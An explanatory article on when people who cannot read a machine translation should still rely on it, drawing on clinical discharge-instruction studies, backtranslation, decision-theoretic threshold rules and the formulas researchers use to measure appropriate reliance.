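# Appropriate reliance on machine translation: what it means, how it is measured, and what studies of users show

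## The problem of using a translation you cannot check

Machine translation (MT) is the use of software to translate text from one language to another, whether with a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a general-purpose large language model such as ChatGPT. More than a billion people use MT, and 99.97% of them are not professional translators, according to estimates cited in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025). Many of these people cannot read one of the two languages, so they have no direct way to check the translation. Researchers who study appropriate reliance try to work out when these people should use the translation anyway.

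An emergency doctor in the United States who reads no Chinese may have to decide whether to give a patient who reads only Chinese discharge instructions translated by Google Translate. These instructions tell the patient their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up care. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) presented 65 physicians with this decision, using sentences from real instructions. One sentence gave the diagnosis as "epilepsy with breakthrough seizures" and recommended two drugs and a week of "clonazepam bridge", a short course of clonazepam to cover a gap in treatment. In the Chinese version, the diagnosis became "seizure of seizure" and the drug became "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Bilingual physicians rated the error as life-threatening, but a doctor who reads no Chinese could not distinguish this sentence from a correct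 one by looking at it.

Those translations are at least three years old. Newer systems do well in some languages. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model Claude Sonnet produced accurate Spanish versions of a sample of 100 such sheets. Results like that are a good reason to worry less, but the doctor still cannot read the translated sheet.

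### Senders, readers and two kinds of error

The doctor is a sender, who writes in a language they know and passes on a translation they cannot read. The patient is a reader, who receives a translation in a language they know but cannot read the original. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues call the sender's situation "outbound translation" in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021).

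The sender of a translation and its reader each miss different kinds of error, which two old terms from MT evaluation help to distinguish. Adequacy is how far a translation keeps the meaning of the original, and fluency is how well formed it is in the target language. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, wrote examples of both kinds of error for an experiment in a language museum in Washington. A Spanish sentence about stepping on letters and signs in many languages became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which is an adequacy error because the English is passable but describes a different action. A sentence about a string instrument in a display case became "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". Xiao and colleagues class this as a fluency error, though "bristle" also gets the instrument wrong, and in practice the two kinds overlap.

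A reader can judge a translation's fluency but has to guess at its adequacy. Suppose a hospital's sheet warns patients to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the original had "changes in sensation". The reader will at least suspect an error. But a translation that leaves out the line about taking rescue medication may still read perfectly well. Both errors come from the scoring guide in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025). A doctor who sends the sheet but cannot read Chinese knows what it should convey, but cannot tell whether the Chinese translation conveys it, or even whether it is good Chinese.

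Quality estimation (QE) software can help somewhat. It takes the original and the machine's output and returns a score, without needing a human translation for comparison. Mehandru and colleagues converted this score into one of three labels for their physicians, the best being that the meaning "is consistent with the source". But *In the Blind* (2026), which used three QE models to pick the best of many candidate translations for an annual test of MT systems, found that the models ranked fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations, an error that a doctor who reads no Chinese might also miss.

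### Why backtranslation is a noisy check

Lay users often check a translation by backtranslation, which means running the output through the software again, back into the original language, and comparing the result with what they wrote. The doctor would get a second English text to compare with the first. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, explained why this comparison can mislead, and tested it.

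A bad back-translation may be the fault of the return translation alone. Somers gave Babelfish, a free online translator of the time, the sentence "Select this link to look at our home page". The Italian was acceptable apart from a possible gender error, but the English back-translation began "Selections this connection in order to watch". A sender who saw only the two English sentences would have rejected a usable translation. Errors in the first translation can also disappear in the return translation, which is more dangerous. The idiom "tit for tat" became "melharuco para o tat" in Portuguese, a meaningless phrase that translated "tit" as the bird and left "tat" unchanged, yet it came back as "tit for tat". Even two good human translators working in opposite directions would not restore a text word for word, so the sender will nearly always see some differences and have to guess which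 of them matter.

These examples are single sentences, so Somers also tested whether the method might work on average. Five free systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each into another language and back. Somers scored the outward and round-trip translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text. Across the 20 pairs of scores, the correlation was −0.04, effectively zero. A second measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered far from good enough. Round-trip scores were often higher than outward scores, especially when the outward translation was poor. This happened because the systems translated word by word when they failed to analyse a sentence, and translating the words back the same way recovered much of the original wording.

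Somers cautioned that both measures count matching words whether or not the sentence makes sense, so human ratings might have given a different result. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with newer neural systems in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* and concluded that round-trip scores do allow accurate automatic evaluation. Their result supports using the method to compare systems over many sentences. It is less useful to the doctor, who has only one sheet, where a single hidden error could do harm. Zouhar and colleagues found that seeing a backtranslation made senders more confident without making the translations better. Still, the physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment caught more of the dangerous errors with a backtranslation than with a QE label, so backtranslation can be useful even though it is unreliable.

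### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

The vocabulary for the doctor's decision comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation and named the ways it goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the result.

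Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, made "appropriate reliance" the goal of design. They give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, which people act on if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own abilities can all keep trust from leading to reliance.

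Trust in a machine translation tool can easily differ from reliance on it. A doctor may distrust Google Translate but use it at three in the morning because no translator is on duty, while another may think it excellent but not use it because the hospital forbids it. Xiao and colleagues found that museum visitors who were not bilingual often relied on faulty translations because they could not assess them and had nothing else to go on, not because they thought them correct. A questionnaire about trust would not reveal this kind of reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise warn against inferring appropriate reliance from measures of trust.

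According to Lee and See, appropriate reliance begins with calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Trust also has to distinguish between tasks, because a system can be good at one and poor at another. Martos and colleagues tested one commercial translation tool on paediatric discharge instructions and found it close to professional translators in Spanish but far behind them in Somali. A doctor's general opinion of translation software could be reasonable on average and still be wrong about at least one of those languages.

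More recent work on AI usually uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance for what the older literature called misuse and disuse. For translation, over-reliance is using an output that one should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting one that one should have used. Carpuat and colleagues see both in the MT literature, with too much trust where errors can do harm and too little use where the tools would have helped. Appropriate reliance is using a translation when that is the better choice and rejecting it otherwise. This definition assumes that someone chooses whether to use the translation, but Carpuat and colleagues note that translation by language models can be covert, a hidden step inside a larger task. A reader who does not know that software translated the text relies on it without making that choice.

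### A translation is not advice

Most research on reliance uses a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which the AI recommends and the person decides. For example, software predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the participant accepts or overrules the prediction. Over-reliance then means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, point out that translation does not fit this set-up. A doctor who uses Google Translate to translate a sheet for a patient gets a Chinese text, but no recommendation about whether to hand it over. The user alone has to decide whether the translation is good enough for its purpose, and the same text might be acceptable in a message to a friend but not in an official document.

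The user also has no answer of their own to compare with the machine's. In many judge-advisor experiments, participants first answer alone, then see the advice, and researchers count how often they switch. Someone asked about a defendant can form an opinion first, but a doctor who knows no Chinese cannot produce a rival translation and has only a hunch about whether the machine's is safe. Ki and colleagues adapt the two-step design by having English speakers with little Spanish judge each Spanish translation twice, before and after they see quality feedback, meaning anything that helps a user judge a translation, such as highlighted errors or a backtranslation. The feedback takes the place of the advice, and Ki and colleagues use "over-reliance" for participants who switch from a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing it. A sender who drops a good translation because of a false warning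 has relied too much on the warning and too little on the translation. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check whether the researchers are measuring reliance on the translation or on the feedback.

Unlike a prediction about reoffending, which turns out right or wrong, a translation of a page can be right in most places and wrong in several ways at once. Martos and colleagues rate errors from 1, where the patient may come to harm, to 5, where care is unaffected. Translating "feeding tube" as "test tube" in an instruction to check its position scores 1. Translating "lethargy" as "excessive sleeping" scores 4, since the effect on care is unclear. They call errors rated 3 or below clinically impactful. That cutoff is sensible, but it is a judgment, and a stricter or laxer one would change which translations count as acceptable. Lee and See likewise treat reliance itself as on or off for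 convenience, while granting that it is often graded.

### What the doctor can do instead

Most of the experiments offer participants two choices, though a real sender has more options. Mehandru and colleagues asked physicians whether they would give the translation to the patient, yes or no. Ki and colleagues offered "safe to share as-is" or "needs bilingual review".

The doctor could send the output as it stands, or rewrite the English and try again. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) mentions short sentences as one way to prevent common failures. The epilepsy sentence, which runs a diagnosis and three drugs together without a full stop, is an obvious candidate for splitting. The software is also less likely to mistranslate "Take clonazepam for one week" than "clonazepam bridge". But the doctor cannot read the new translation either, and so cannot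 tell whether the rewriting worked.

The sender can also warn the patient that software produced the translation and that they should ask about anything odd. This helps only with errors the patient can notice, like the poetry, and not with the missing line about medication. The translation system can also warn the sender. Savoldi and colleagues cite earlier research in which users disliked systems that withheld doubtful translations and preferred a warning.

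The doctor can also ask for a human translator. In US healthcare, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation of a medical document when accuracy is essential, though Mehandru and colleagues told their physicians to set legal concerns aside. According to Martos and colleagues, a written translation may arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more commonly takes several days, by which time the patient has left. Human translators also make mistakes. In the same study, 20% of the professionally translated Chinese passages contained a clinically impactful error, compared with 52% of the machine-translated ones.

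The remaining option is to give the patient nothing in Chinese. This can seem cautious, and it is also what usually happens. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their instructions in it. How much harm this does depends on whether an interpreter has explained the instructions. Mehandru and colleagues asked the physicians in their study to assume that an interpreter had already gone through them aloud with the patient. In that case the sheet is a reminder, and withholding a doubtful one does little harm. Without an interpreter, the sheet may be all the patient has to go on, so a bad sheet and no sheet are both more dangerous.

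The same Chinese text could be right to hand over in one situation and wrong in another. Mehandru and colleagues call appropriate reliance "a moving target", by which they mean that it is hard to define in a measurable way and that it depends on the context and field of use. In their own study, they scored handing over a translation as correct if bilingual physicians had judged it adequate and as incorrect if not, even when the same physicians rated the clinical risk of an inadequate sentence as mild at most. Whether such a score captures the better choice for the patient is an open question, and it arises for every study that quantifies reliance.

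## When relying on a translation is the better choice

The doctor cannot know whether the Chinese sheet is right, but can compare the likely results of handing it over and of doing something else. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choices under uncertainty, this means multiplying each possible loss by its probability. A simple version needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the machine translation contains a harmful error, and q the chance that the human alternative, usually a professional translation, contains one. Let L be the loss if the patient acts on such an error, and c the loss from obtaining the alternative, including its price and any harm from waiting for it.

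Handing over the machine translation has an expected loss of p × L. The alternative has an expected loss of q × L plus the cost c, which someone pays whether or not the machine was wrong. Relying on the machine is the better choice when p × L is smaller than q × L + c, which rearranges to:

(p − q) × L < c

The left side is the extra risk of using the machine, and the right side is the burden of avoiding it. If the machine makes no more harmful errors than the translator, the left side is zero or less, and the alternative isn't worth using however much is at stake. Martos and colleagues found something close to this in Spanish, where 7% of passages contained a clinically impactful error whether software or a professional had translated them. In Chinese, the rates were 52% for software and 20% for professionals, a difference of 0.32. A doctor in that case should wait for the professional unless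 waiting would do more than about a third as much harm as the error. Even if L and c stay the same, a better system can change the answer by lowering p, as the accurate Spanish sheets in Carreras Tartak and colleagues' study suggest.

### Leaflets, pills and the night shift

Suppose a museum wants to put the words "Take one" in Chinese beside a stack of free leaflets. Software has a 10% chance of making a harmful error in the translation, and a human translator has a 2% chance. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the translation is wrong, a few visitors take two leaflets or none, a loss of perhaps 1 on a scale where hiring a translator costs 5. Using the software adds an expected loss of only 0.08, which is less than the cost of the translator, so the museum should use the machine's version.

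A doctor wants to put the same words on a pill bottle, where an error could mean a loss of 1,000. The extra risk is now 80. If a translator can translate them within two hours, at a loss of 20, the doctor should wait. At three in the morning the machine translation is no more reliable, but there may be no translator until the afternoon, and the patient needs the drug tonight. If leaving the patient without written directions for that long means a loss of 200, the doctor should hand over the machine translation.

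Pym, who analyses translation as a form of risk management, considers machine translation appropriate for texts with low communicative risk, where little depends on the translation succeeding. That advice fits the leaflets and the daytime pill bottle but not the night shift, because the choice also depends on the alternative, which can be worse. In American hospitals it often is, since most patients who need translated instructions go home without them. When the alternative is a sheet in English, q is zero, since there is no translation to be wrong, and c is the harm of going home with instructions the patient cannot read.

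The rule uses the same L for every error, though a machine that omits the line about rescue medication does more harm than a translator who picks a clumsy word. It also requires p and L for the particular sheet being translated. A sheet that lists six drugs gives the software more chances to make an error, and an error can do the patient more harm. A hospital that multiplied its average error rate by its average loss would underestimate the danger of that sheet. *The threshold model revisited*, a paper on the medical version of the rule, treats this dependence between probabilities and losses as a separate case.

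Pauker and Kassirer worked out that medical version for doctors who must decide whether to treat without being sure of the diagnosis. The therapeutic threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*). Above it, the doctor should treat. For a translation, the corresponding threshold is q + c/L, and the doctor should hand over the text if p is below it. Pauker and Kassirer also showed that a further test is worth running only if its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold. If the probability is too low or too high for that, the doctor will do the same thing whatever the result.

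### What a quality label is worth

A QE label and a backtranslation are both tests in this sense, and either is worth having only if it could change what the doctor does. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly proposes valuing AI explanations in general by how much they could improve a particular decision.

Mehandru and colleagues showed physicians 28 sentences. Bilingual physicians judged that nine of the machine translations carried a moderate or worse clinical risk. Two of the nine were among the 14 sentences with the best QE label, "consistent", and the other seven were among the 14 with a lower label. For a doctor who sees no label, the probability p that a translation carries such a risk is therefore 9/28, or about 0.32. For a doctor who sees the label, p is 2/14, or about 0.14, for a "consistent" sentence and 7/14, or 0.50, for any other.

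If we assume for simplicity that a human translator makes no harmful errors (q = 0), the doctor should share a sentence when p is below c/L. The doctor should never share if c/L is less than 0.14, because even a "consistent" sentence is too risky, and should always share if c/L is more than 0.50, whatever the label. The label changes the decision only between those two values, when a harmful error is between two and seven times as bad as having to use the alternative.

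The table gives the total cost of handling all 28 sentences, counting one human translation as 1. Following the label means using the machine translations of the 14 sentences labelled "consistent" and sending the other 14 to a translator.

| Cost of one harmful error | Hand over all 28 | Send all 28 to a translator | Follow the label | Know which nine are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 28 | 16 | 9 |
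| 3 | 27 | 28 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 | 36 | 28 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 90 | 28 | 34 | 9 |

When an error costs 4 and a human translation costs 1, a doctor without the label does best to send everything to a human translator, for a total cost of 28. Following the label lowers the total to 22, from two errors at 4 each and 14 human translations. A perfect label would lower it to 9, so this label saves 6 of a possible 19. Following the label is worse than ignoring it when an error costs 10. It is also worse when an error costs no more than a human translation, since the doctor may as well use every machine translation.

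In one respect, the label was more useful than these counts suggest, because both harmful errors among the "consistent" sentences were moderate. A doctor who followed the label would have held back the three worst sentences. But the distinction between the two lower labels did not help identify harmful sentences, since half of the sentences with each label were harmful. With so few sentences, much of this could be chance. One more harmful sentence in the "consistent" group would move the lower limit of the useful range from 0.14 to 0.21, and one fewer would move it to 0.07.

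Mehandru and colleagues also chose the sentences to be error-prone, so the range does not apply to ordinary discharge sheets. They cite a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues, in which 8% of Google Translate's Chinese sentences risked clinically significant harm. If the label still flagged seven in nine harmful sentences at this lower rate, and still wrongly flagged seven in 19 of the others, p would be about 0.03 for a "consistent" sentence and 0.16 for the rest. The label would then be useful when an error was roughly 6 to 34 times as bad as the alternative, which is a more plausible ratio for a drug dose.

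The example also bears on a dispute about what makes feedback useful. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If software reports that a maze has a way out, for example, a person can check by tracing the path it highlights. *Explanations are a Means to an End* counters that feedback can also help by being statistically related to the right answer, as the QE label is. A doctor who reads no Chinese can't use the label to verify a translation, but "consistent" sentences were less than a third as likely to be harmful as the others. The doctor has to know those rates to use the label this way, though, and the instructions to the physicians described the labels without giving the rates.

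### Relying too much and relying on the wrong sentences

The table assumes that the doctor follows a policy exactly. A real doctor may hand over too many or too few translations, or a sensible number but the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to measure the losses from these two kinds of mistake separately.

The rational benchmark, R, is the average payoff of an imagined rational decision-maker who sees the same information as the participants and always picks the option with the better expected payoff. The rational baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher. The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that judging case by case can add to the payoff.

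Guo and colleagues then compute the participants' payoff, B, and their reliance level, which is how often they chose the AI's answer when it differed from the human's. Rᵐ is the best payoff the rational decision-maker could get if forced to choose the AI exactly that often. Reliance loss, R − Rᵐ, is the payoff lost by relying on the AI at the wrong rate. Discrimination loss, Rᵐ − B, is the payoff lost by relying on it in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline to put different experiments on one scale.

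Their set-up assumes that participants have an answer of their own, which the sender of a translation lacks. But the arithmetic works for any two options with payoffs, so a human translation can replace the missing answer. In the earlier case, an error adds 4 to the total and following the label gives a total of 22. One doctor gives the machine 14 sentences, the right number, but ignores the labels and takes seven from each group. These contain 4.5 harmful errors on average, which brings the total to 32. The excess of 10 is all discrimination loss. Another doctor understands the labels but gives the machine only seven of the "consistent" sentences, for an average total of 25. That excess of 3 is reliance loss. Persuading the first doctor to distrust the machine could lower the total to 28 at best, while learning to use the labels would lower it to 22. The second doctor only needs to trust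 the best label more.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their scores. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from human judgement. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those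 who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

A later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), reports similar evidence. In one experiment, the AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of the information that could have improved the decisions, while the decisions people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%. None of these studies involved translation. If people who send translated messages behave similarly, a general warning that software makes mistakes will help them less than feedback that shows which sentences are translated well and which are not.

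Estimating the benchmark is harder than the worked example suggests. When every case is a different text, researchers see each one only once, so a "rational" decision-maker fitted to the data seems to know every answer in advance. Guo and colleagues treated the resulting benchmark as an upper limit and checked their conclusions against a lower limit, obtained by grouping similar cases. Translation studies have the same problem, since hardly any two sentences are alike.

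### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

A doctor shares two machine-translated sentences labelled "consistent", and one is fine but the other turns out to be harmful. If the stakes justified sharing sentences with that label, both decisions were good and one was unlucky. But the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, like the ones Raees and Papangelis still use, depend only on whether the advice was correct. By those definitions, the doctor relied appropriately on the first sentence and inappropriately on the second.

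Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, and illustrate its flaw with two loan applications whose recorded details are identical. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the advice was then "appropriate" in one case and not in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting the AI's recommendation when one can expect it to do better than the human. The threshold rule is also based on expected performance, but it includes the cost of the human alternative, so relying on the machine can be the better choice even when it is worse than the translator.

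Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, make the same distinction using the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast, which is not a bad decision just because it stays dry. They add that researchers can fault participants' decisions only if the participants had enough information to work out the best choice, including how they would be scored. Of 39 studies that found flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this requirement in at least one experimental treatment. A physician who does not know how bad it is to withhold a well-translated sentence has to guess, and two physicians who guess differently may both be choosing sensibly.

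People find it hard to ignore outcomes when judging decisions. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. Participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, but still rated the thinking more favourably when the result was good. The first experiment had 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it in a preregistered study with 692.

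An error in a translated sheet is already there when a doctor decides whether to rely on it, and a bilingual colleague might find it in a minute, whereas nobody can check today whether a borrower will default next year. Bad luck is therefore a weaker excuse for relying on a bad translation than for making a bad loan. Asking a colleague to check is another option, though it takes time and effort. A doctor who could easily have had the sheet checked and did not ask made a poor decision, even if the sheet was fine. Outcomes are still useful evidence over many decisions, because luck averages out. Guo and colleagues rely on this when they compare average payoffs.

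### When L is unknown and falls on someone else

No hospital has a figure for L, but when q is zero the rule needs only the ratio c/L, which can be estimated by questioning doctors. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which means a threshold of a 10% risk of cancer. For translation, we can ask how many sentences, at most, a doctor would send to a human translator to catch one harmful error. An answer of ten puts c/L at 0.1. For the 28 sentences, the QE label is worth using if the answer is between two and seven.

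Doctors and patients will choose different thresholds. Vickers and colleagues therefore plot the net benefit of a test over the range of reasonable thresholds, next to the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. A test that has the highest net benefit across the range is worth using even if people don't agree on a threshold. The table of the 28 sentences is a crude version of such a plot, and researchers could draw a full plot for any kind of quality feedback.

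The threshold people give when asked may not be sound. De Rooij and colleagues found that clinicians said they would treat pulmonary tuberculosis once its probability reached 20% to 50%, while the threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment was 2% to 3%. One explanation they offer is that clinicians give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. A doctor with the same tendency would withhold translated sheets that patients would be better off having, because the doctor would give more weight to harm from a wrong translation than to harm from not providing one. De Rooij and colleagues also note that the calculations leave out things that matter to clinicians, such as regret and pressure on scarce resources, so the gap is not necessarily all error.

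The person who decides whether to use machine translation is rarely the one most affected by the choice. The patient bears the harm of a translation error and most of the harm of going home without instructions they can read. Using a human translator takes some of the doctor's time and the hospital's money. A doctor who thinks mainly about the queue in the waiting room will use the software too much. One who fears a lawsuit may use it too little, because they are weighing a loss that isn't the patient's. Mehandru and colleagues removed this second distortion by telling the physicians in their study to disregard lawsuits, but it remains in real hospitals.

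Vickers and colleagues expect a doctor's threshold to reflect a conversation with the patient. A parent of young children, for instance, may want to find any lethal cancer early, even if that means an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor whose patient speaks only Chinese needs an interpreter for that conversation. If an interpreter is there to explain the instructions aloud, the doctor can also ask whether the patient would rather have a machine translation now or a professional one in three days. Martos and colleagues warn against presuming to know how families weigh quality against speed.

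Even with the right L, the rule can leave some patients worse off than others. In Somali, the software that Martos and colleagues tested made clinically impactful errors in 92% of passages, against 13% for professionals. Even if a hospital applied the rule correctly to every sheet, its Spanish-speaking patients might get instructions at once while its Somali-speaking patients waited for days. Martos and colleagues want better software for languages like Somali, so that hospitals don't have to choose between accepting poor translations and leaving those patients out.

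## How appropriate reliance is turned into a number

To measure appropriate reliance on translations, researchers have to score people's decisions, and the result can depend as much on the formula as on the people. Suppose a sender decides whether to share each of ten translated sentences. For each sentence, the sender then sees a QE label that recommends sharing or withholding it, decides again, and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers score each decision against a gold label, which is the judgement of bilingual experts. The entries in this table are invented.

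| Sentence | Gold label | First decision | QE label | Final decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | share | share | share | share | 5 |
| 2 | share | share | share | share | 4 |
| 3 | share | share | share | share | 4 |
| 4 | share | share | withhold | withhold | 3 |
| 5 | share | share | withhold | share | 2 |
| 6 | share | withhold | share | share | 4 |
| 7 | withhold | withhold | withhold | withhold | 5 |
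| 8 | withhold | share | withhold | withhold | 4 |
| 9 | withhold | share | withhold | share | 3 |
| 10 | withhold | share | share | share | 4 |

The sender got six sentences right alone and seven after seeing the labels. The next table shows how the same decisions score on the measures that researchers use most.

| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | correct final decisions ÷ all decisions | 7/10 |
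| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the QE label ÷ all decisions | 8/10 |
| Switch rate | switches to the label's answer ÷ first decisions that differed from the label | 3/5 |
| Over-reliance | wrong labels followed ÷ all wrong labels | 2/3 |
| Under-reliance | right labels not followed ÷ all right labels | 1/7 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | wrong first decisions corrected to match a right label ÷ all wrong first decisions with a right label | 2/3 |
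| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first decisions kept despite a wrong label ÷ all right first decisions with a wrong label | 1/2 |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA) | (confidence in correct decisions − confidence in wrong ones) ÷ (5 × number of decisions) | 0.36 |

The agreement and switch rates don't use the gold label, so they measure how much the QE label influenced the sender but not whether it helped. The over-reliance score uses the gold label, but it counts sentence 10, where the sender wanted to share a bad translation and the QE label supported sharing it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to counting such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have made the same mistake without it. Their two measures, RAIR and RSR, exclude every case where the advice matches the first decision. *Biased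 Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also infers reliance only from disagreements.

In the example, the sender's first decision was wrong and the label was right on sentences 6, 8 and 9. The sender switched on two of the three, so RAIR is 2/3. On sentences 4 and 5, the sender's first decision was right and the label was wrong. The sender kept that decision on one of the two, so RSR is 1/2. Both measures, like Guo and colleagues' benchmark, require a first decision made without the advice.

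Schemmer and colleagues report RAIR and RSR as two separate numbers. They also propose a yes-or-no standard, by which reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The sender just misses this standard, because 7 out of 10 only equals the label's own score. Someone who followed every label without reading anything would also have scored 7, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call the success rate of the best such shortcut an item's "AI floor", and argue that test designers should estimate it before using the item.

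Measures with the same name can give different results. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance divides the number of right decisions changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements, giving 1/5 for this sender. Ki and colleagues divide the same count by the total number of decisions, giving 1/10. The table gives 2/3, so over-reliance for the same ten decisions is 67%, 20% or 10%, depending on the measure.

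### Three views of the same choice

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten take the "traditional" view, which compares only the advice and the final decision with the right answer. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two take the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is about whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms their decisions. The next table applies all three views to the ten sentences.

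| Sentences | First decision, label, final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 7 | right, right, right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| 4 | right, wrong, wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| 5 | right, wrong, right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
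| 6, 8 | wrong, right, right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| 9 | wrong, right, wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| 10 | wrong, wrong, wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

On sentences 6 and 8, the sender corrected a mistake because of the label. This is appropriate reliance under the traditional view and a beneficial kind of over-reliance under the dominance view. In two other possible sequences, which do not occur here, the label supports the sender's decision but the sender changes it anyway, either abandoning a right decision or correcting a wrong one. Under the traditional view, the first is under-reliance and the second is appropriate reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues count neither.

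The experiments in the review also report different combinations of measures. Sixteen report accuracy, 13 over-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight under-reliance. Comparing two experiments is often difficult because they have no measure in common or use the same name for measures calculated with different formulas.

In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers. Raees and Papangelis see this as a weakness, since a crowd worker playing a doctor may not decide as a doctor would. The objection is weaker for translation, where most users are amateurs, but a crowd worker still has little to lose from a bad decision. The tasks listed in the review include spotting fake hotel reviews, identifying birds and approving loans, but not translation, and most have one right answer. Raees and Papangelis warn that the output of generative AI often has no single right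 answer and may need other measures.

### Why confidence-weighted accuracy does not reward calibration

Mehandru and colleagues and Ki and colleagues, in two of the main experiments on translation, use confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA). A correct decision scores the user's stated confidence divided by five, and a wrong decision scores the negative of that amount. CWA is the average score over all decisions and runs from −1 to 1. For example, if a sender's confidence ratings add up to 28 for seven correct decisions and 10 for three wrong ones, CWA is (28 − 10)/50, or 0.36.

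Mehandru and colleagues present CWA as a single measure of accurate decisions and well-calibrated confidence, since a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. But a confident correct decision also earns more. If a is the chance that a decision is right and c the stated confidence, the expected score is:

a × c/5 − (1 − a) × c/5 = (2a − 1) × c/5

When a is above one half, the expected score grows with c, so claiming full confidence scores highest. A sender with a 60% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.12 by reporting a confidence of 3 and 0.20 by reporting 5. With only two options, a sender who thinks their choice is probably wrong should pick the other one, so claiming less than full confidence never helps. If the sender in the example had answered 5 every time, their CWA would have risen from 0.36 to 0.40 without any improvement in their decisions.

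The Brier score, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts, does reward calibration. The sender states a probability p of being right and loses (1 − p)² if right and p² if wrong. The expected loss is:

a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals a, so a sender minimizes their expected loss by reporting honestly. For a sender with a 60% chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.24 if they state 60% and 0.40 if they claim certainty.

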